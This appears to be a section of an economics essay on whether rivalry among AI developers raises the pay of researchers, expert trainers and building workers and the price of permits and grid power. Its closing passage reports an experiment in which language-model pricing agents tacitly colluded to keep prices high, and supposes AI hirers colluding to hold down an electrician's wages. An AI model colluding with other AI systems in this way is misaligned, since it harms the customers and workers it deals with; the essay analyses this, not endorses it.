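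Votes are not a permanent protection, however. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War, and in his last speech Abraham Lincoln favoured giving the vote to Black men who had served. The Constitution protected Black men's right to vote from 1870. But the federal government withdrew its support, and by 1900, as Hornbeck and Naidu recount, most southern states had used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black people from voting. Planters still depended on Black workers, but this did not protect the workers' political rights and arguably gave planters a reason to remove them.

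The history of armies is a weak guide to what would happen if AI systems stopped needing people. Governments that no longer need mass armies still need workers and taxpayers, so voting rights have never been tested in a country whose government needed nothing from its people. Soldiers were also citizens of the state that needed them, whereas a town that sells a permit to an AI system gets no vote on what that system does next. Its residents can vote only in human elections, which will help them only as long as human governments can make AI systems obey the law.

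## What AI developers pay now for people, sites and power

AI developers already pay for people, sites and power. They hire researchers, doctors and electricians, ask towns for permits, and buy power from grids that have little to spare. Many of these prices rose in 2025 and 2026. Rising prices show scarcity, but not that rivalry caused it, because a single company that suddenly wanted a lot more could raise prices just as much. Measuring the effect of rivalry would require comparing similar workers or sites, some with one bidder and others with several.

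Today's bidders are companies, so their behaviour is limited evidence about AI systems that spend their own money. It can show how much rich buyers will pay for a few people they badly want, and whether pay falls when a machine learns to do the work. It is a poor guide to whether AI systems would use force, because companies answer to courts and depend on investors who can stop funding them.

### Leading researchers

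In July 2025, news reports said that Meta had offered top AI researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) describes the companies' conflicting accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, said the reported sums were real and cheap for the value involved. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

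Company pay records are more reliable. Pave (2026), which collects them from more than 9,000 companies, found that AI research scientists hired at a senior level received shares worth a median of $4.09 million on top of their salaries. Engineers at the same level got less than half as much in shares, although their salaries were similar. Scientists hired in the past six months also had salaries up to 10 per cent higher than those of colleagues already at their level. Employers seem to raise pay mainly when they are trying to recruit someone, which fits the bidding model.

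宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. Suppose she would add 10 to whichever company hired her and cost the other 30, because it would fall behind. A company with no rival would pay at most 10. With a rival, each would pay up to 40, since hiring her also avoids the loss of 30. If the bidding reaches 40, the winner has paid 30 more than she adds and the loser is also 30 worse off, so both would have done better if neither had hired her.

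That gives them a strong reason to stop competing, and technology companies have done so before. In 2010 six of them, including Apple and Google, settled a US Justice Department case over agreements not to approach one another's staff. The economist Matthew Gibson compared salaries at the companies involved with salaries elsewhere, before and after the investigation began, and estimated that the agreements had lowered pay by 5.6 per cent. This comparison does separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of demand, but the agreements covered only some employers, so a single employer might have paid even less.

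Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that ByteDance used to be China's most generous employer of AI researchers, but that Tencent became a major rival in the past year. Over that year, the minimum pay an ordinary researcher at a large company would accept rose from 1 million yuan to 2 million, or nearly $300,000. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI model team, about 30 of them for Tencent. The timing suggests that competition from Tencent raised pay, but pay might have risen anyway, because several smaller Chinese developers also raised money or listed their shares and so had more to spend on researchers.

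These figures describe a small group. Max Xiao, a recruiter interviewed in Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, says that most people's annual cash pay may still be 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Wallstreetcn quotes a headhunter who says that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model from scratch. Companies mostly want these people for their experience of what works. Unlike an electrician's repair skill, which can be sold every week, this know-how becomes less scarce when a researcher changes jobs, because the new colleagues learn it too.

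AI has not yet made these researchers cheap to hire. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30 per cent of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that its programmers had accepted, and coding systems have improved a great deal since. The share of code involving AI is a poor measure of how many people a company could do without, because people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. Wallstreetcn reports that one full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. If AI makes code cheaper, a researcher's value may depend more on avoiding bad experiments.

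The premium paid to AI researchers could end before AI learns to do their work. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, according to 宁明亮Seerning, and Amazon's spending will soon exceed the cash its business brings in. If investors became unwilling to fund this, companies could stop bidding for researchers who were still as hard to replace as before.

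### Experts who train the models

AI developers also pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write difficult questions and grade AI models' answers. The experts usually work through platforms such as Mercor and Surge AI. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor pays $111 an hour on average and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors. The average for all AI trainers is $31 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers.

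Mercor's chief executive, who has an interest in describing demand as strong, says that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. In the bidding model, a shortage that large would push pay up to the most that developers would offer. But one doctor on the platform says that the hourly rate matches his pay as a doctor, which looks more like the least he would accept. Either the developers value his work at little more than that, or they are not really bidding for him, since he deals with Mercor rather than with them.

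Platforms pay very different rates for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares the rates they advertised in late 2026 for jobs open to US residents. In a typical category of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The categories are broad, so some of the gap probably reflects different jobs. But if workers could easily move between platforms, a gap that large should shrink.

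Rivalry also does little for people whom a platform can easily replace. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Victoria, a communications expert who worked for a leading AI developer through one of these platforms. The client cut the time allowed for each task and refused to pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. Victoria and her colleagues then had to compete for tasks. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, so there may be a shortage of certain experts and a surplus of other workers.

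Pay also depends on where people live. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines (Cook, *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*). The doctors have scarcer skills, but they also have much better alternatives to this work.

It is harder to tell whether rates are falling as the models improve. Reports from the second half of 2026 put Mercor's average at $105, $111 and about $125 an hour. These figures are too inconsistent to show a trend, and the job board's comparison covers only 28 days. The amount of work may be a better indicator. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل* reports that projects in a field start to shrink once the model has learned the skill. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said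 the model needed her less within a few weeks.

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, said in Dagens PS that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer half an hour later. Platforms can keep paying high rates by moving on to harder questions or new subjects, so the average rate could stay the same while one group of experts after another runs out of work.

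Replacement by AI already affects freelancers who write, design or program for ordinary customers. In a September 2026 survey, PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 28.7 per cent of them had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports that the survey included 144 freelancers, so that figure could easily be off by seven points. Even so, 45 per cent had more work than a year earlier and only 15 per cent had less. Among people who needed this kind of work, 57.5 per cent used AI to do it themselves and 19.1 per cent paid somebody.

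### Electricians, plumbers and builders

Building data centres requires many of the same workers as building houses and offices. Of the firms that described the effects of data centres in a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 58 per cent said data centres had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49 per cent reported more pressure on wages. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* cites a local electrician in Abilene, Texas, near a large data-centre project for OpenAI, who says that the data-centre sites pay at least three times what he can offer and that one firm lost 42 workers in a day.

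Broader data show a smaller difference. Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots* uses the payroll records of small and medium-sized businesses from December 2023 to December 2025 to compare the tenth of US counties with the most data-centre capacity to all the others. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports results from the recruitment platform Skillit, which compares projects instead of counties.

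| Comparison | Difference in pay |
|---|---|
| Seven building trades in data-centre counties and elsewhere (Gusto) | +7.1%, or +5.8% after allowing for living costs, trade and company size |
| Plumbers and pipefitters only (Gusto) | +20% |
| Electricians only (Gusto) | −2.5% |
| Data-centre projects and other building projects (Skillit, in Scripps News) | about +32% |

Gusto thinks its surprising result for electricians arises because its data leave out the large unionised contractors that do much of the electrical work on data centres. Skillit's 32 per cent may partly reflect longer hours or scarcer skills. Neither comparison proves that data centres raised wages, because developers may choose places where wages were already higher.

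Neither the Abilene example nor Gusto's ranking isolates the effect of rivalry between AI developers. In Abilene, one very large project is outbidding local homebuilders, and it would do so even if there were no other AI developers. Gusto ranks counties by capacity, not by the number of developers. A better test would compare two similar counties that each need 1,000 electricians, one with a single developer and the other with four. Any extra pay in the second county would be the premium due to competition.

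Wages also appear to fall back, or at least stop rising, when construction ends. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* uses data up to 2024 to compare places where companies built a large data centre with places where they announced one and then cancelled it. Employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent over the first decade, but a typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs and wages did not change. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) does find higher wages. It predicts where data centres would grow from places' earlier access to long-distance fibre-optic cables and their past share of college students. It also finds that construction employment rose mainly in the short term. The Brookings study includes only 52 cancelled projects, so the effect on wages remains uncertain.

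Developers can also respond to high wages by training more people. Meta is contributing to a $115 million academy that will teach building trades on data-centre sites. If it works, the larger supply of electricians may reduce their wage premium long before robots can do the job.

### Towns and their permits

Until recently, many American states and towns competed to attract data centres by offering tax breaks. A campus built by a company such as Google or Amazon can be one of a county's largest taxpayers. The tax is in effect the county's charge for hosting the campus, and a tax break is a discount on it. If a campus would owe 50 a year and the county waives 30, the county still receives 20, but a rival county may offer to waive 35. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings.

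Some of these discounts were probably unnecessary. Brookings estimates that tax breaks come to about 2 per cent of construction costs in counties with data centres that the big technology companies built for themselves. These companies choose sites mainly for their power, land and fibre connections, so a town that has all three may be able to charge more than it thinks. For data centres that rent space to other companies, tax breaks amount to 62 per cent of investment, and the owners might well go elsewhere without them.

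Communities have become much less willing to host data centres. Brookings counts more than 100 communities that have passed moratoriums, and more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which used to offer some of the largest tax breaks, are reconsidering them. In the November 2026 midterms voters backed several local limits, and Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants to pause new approvals across the state.

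Developers have started to offer better terms. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would not ask towns to reduce its property taxes and would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of its power. Microsoft was responding to public opposition, not to a rival's higher bid, so refusals can improve the terms even where only one company wants the site. But many refusals are not attempts to get a better price. Residents who dislike the noise or the loss of farmland may reject any amount a developer would pay.

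Developers often negotiate with landowners and towns in private, sometimes under confidentiality agreements, so it is difficult to compare sites that had one bidder with sites that had several. Changes in local prices are easier to observe, and show that the people who give consent are not always the ones who gain. Brookings finds that house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. The owner of a $300,000 house would gain $6,000 to $15,000 without signing anything, while a tenant might face a higher rent. Both would also pay for electricity, and Fortune (2026) reported that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 per cent after a data centre began operating, in counties where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect.

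### Power and ways round the grid

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in thirteen eastern states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions in which power companies promise to have generating capacity available in a future year. The cost of these promises rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centres accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase, according to Brookings. PJM's independent market monitor concluded that data centres were responsible for nearly half of the $63.6 billion charged over the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

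PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026) reports the July 2026 result, a price of $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119,000 per megawatt per year, which is the most that federal regulators allow. PJM bought 99 per cent of what power companies offered and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target. Only 525 megawatts came from new or upgraded power plants. The price was slightly lower than in the previous auction only because the cap was lower. While the price is at the cap, additional demand worsens the shortage but doesn't increase what power plant owners earn.

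The prices in these auctions reflect how scarce capacity is, but they don't show whether AI developers are competing for it. PJM buys capacity on behalf of everyone who uses the grid, so one company that needed another 5,000 megawatts would affect the price as much as ten companies that needed 500 each. Regulators' price limits also weaken plant owners' bargaining power. Besides the overall cap, PJM restricts what owners of existing plants may ask when a few suppliers could otherwise hold out for a very high price. The governors of all thirteen states helped set the cap to protect households, which do not bid in the auctions.

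Developers can compete more directly outside the auction. In June 2026 PJM began helping large users sign contracts with new power plants, often for ten years or more. It also plans to let data centres connect to the grid if they agree to cut their use when supplies are tight. In August PJM asked regulators to approve a special purchase of extra capacity. According to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, the plan will work only if states prevent the cost from falling on ordinary customers. PJM expects that data centre demand could grow by 70,000 megawatts by 2038.

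A developer can also generate its own power. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began running its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity in time. People living nearby objected to the pollution. xAI still needed official consent for the turbines, and in 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15.

A rough calculation shows why a developer would do this. Suppose turbines cost $2 million per megawatt, and loan repayments and maintenance come to 12 per cent of that each year. Before fuel, that is $240,000 per megawatt a year, about twice the capped auction price, so a developer with a grid connection would have no reason to buy them. But if each megawatt of computing earns $5 million a year after other costs, a developer who waited a year for a connection would lose $5 million per megawatt, far more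 than the turbines would cost.

For the same reason, a connection that is ready today is worth a lot to a developer, at least until turbines are available. A regulated utility usually cannot charge extra for this, because it has to sell power at approved rates, so the gain may go to whoever owns the land beside the connection.

### AI systems as buyers

A few experiments have made AI systems act as buyers or competitors. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, found suppliers and set the prices. People at Andon Labs restocked the shop, and Claude's instructions included the hourly fee for their work. Claude was therefore paying for human labour, but it did not bargain over the rate, and no rival competed for the same workers.

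The shop lost money. Claude sold some items below cost, and customers talked it into discounts and free products. This version of Claude was an early 2025 model, and newer models may be much harder to exploit. An AI system this generous would pay people well, but it would soon run out of money and stop bidding.

Another experiment tested whether AI systems compete when they have a reason not to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two AI systems based on language models set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. Each system could see past prices and sales and was told to maximize long-run profit. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not message each other. Their prices still settled well above the competitive level, though small changes in the wording of the instructions affected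 how far above.

The systems in that experiment were sellers, and systems that hired people would gain by keeping wages low instead of prices high. Suppose A and B both need the electrician every week, and each has learned that a higher offer only leads the other to raise its own. They might then hire her in alternate weeks, and her pay could stay close to 10 without any agreement for a court to find. This would be harder in a real labour market, because wages are often private and a system may not know what its rival has offered. The electrician could help herself by keeping each offer secret from the other bidder.
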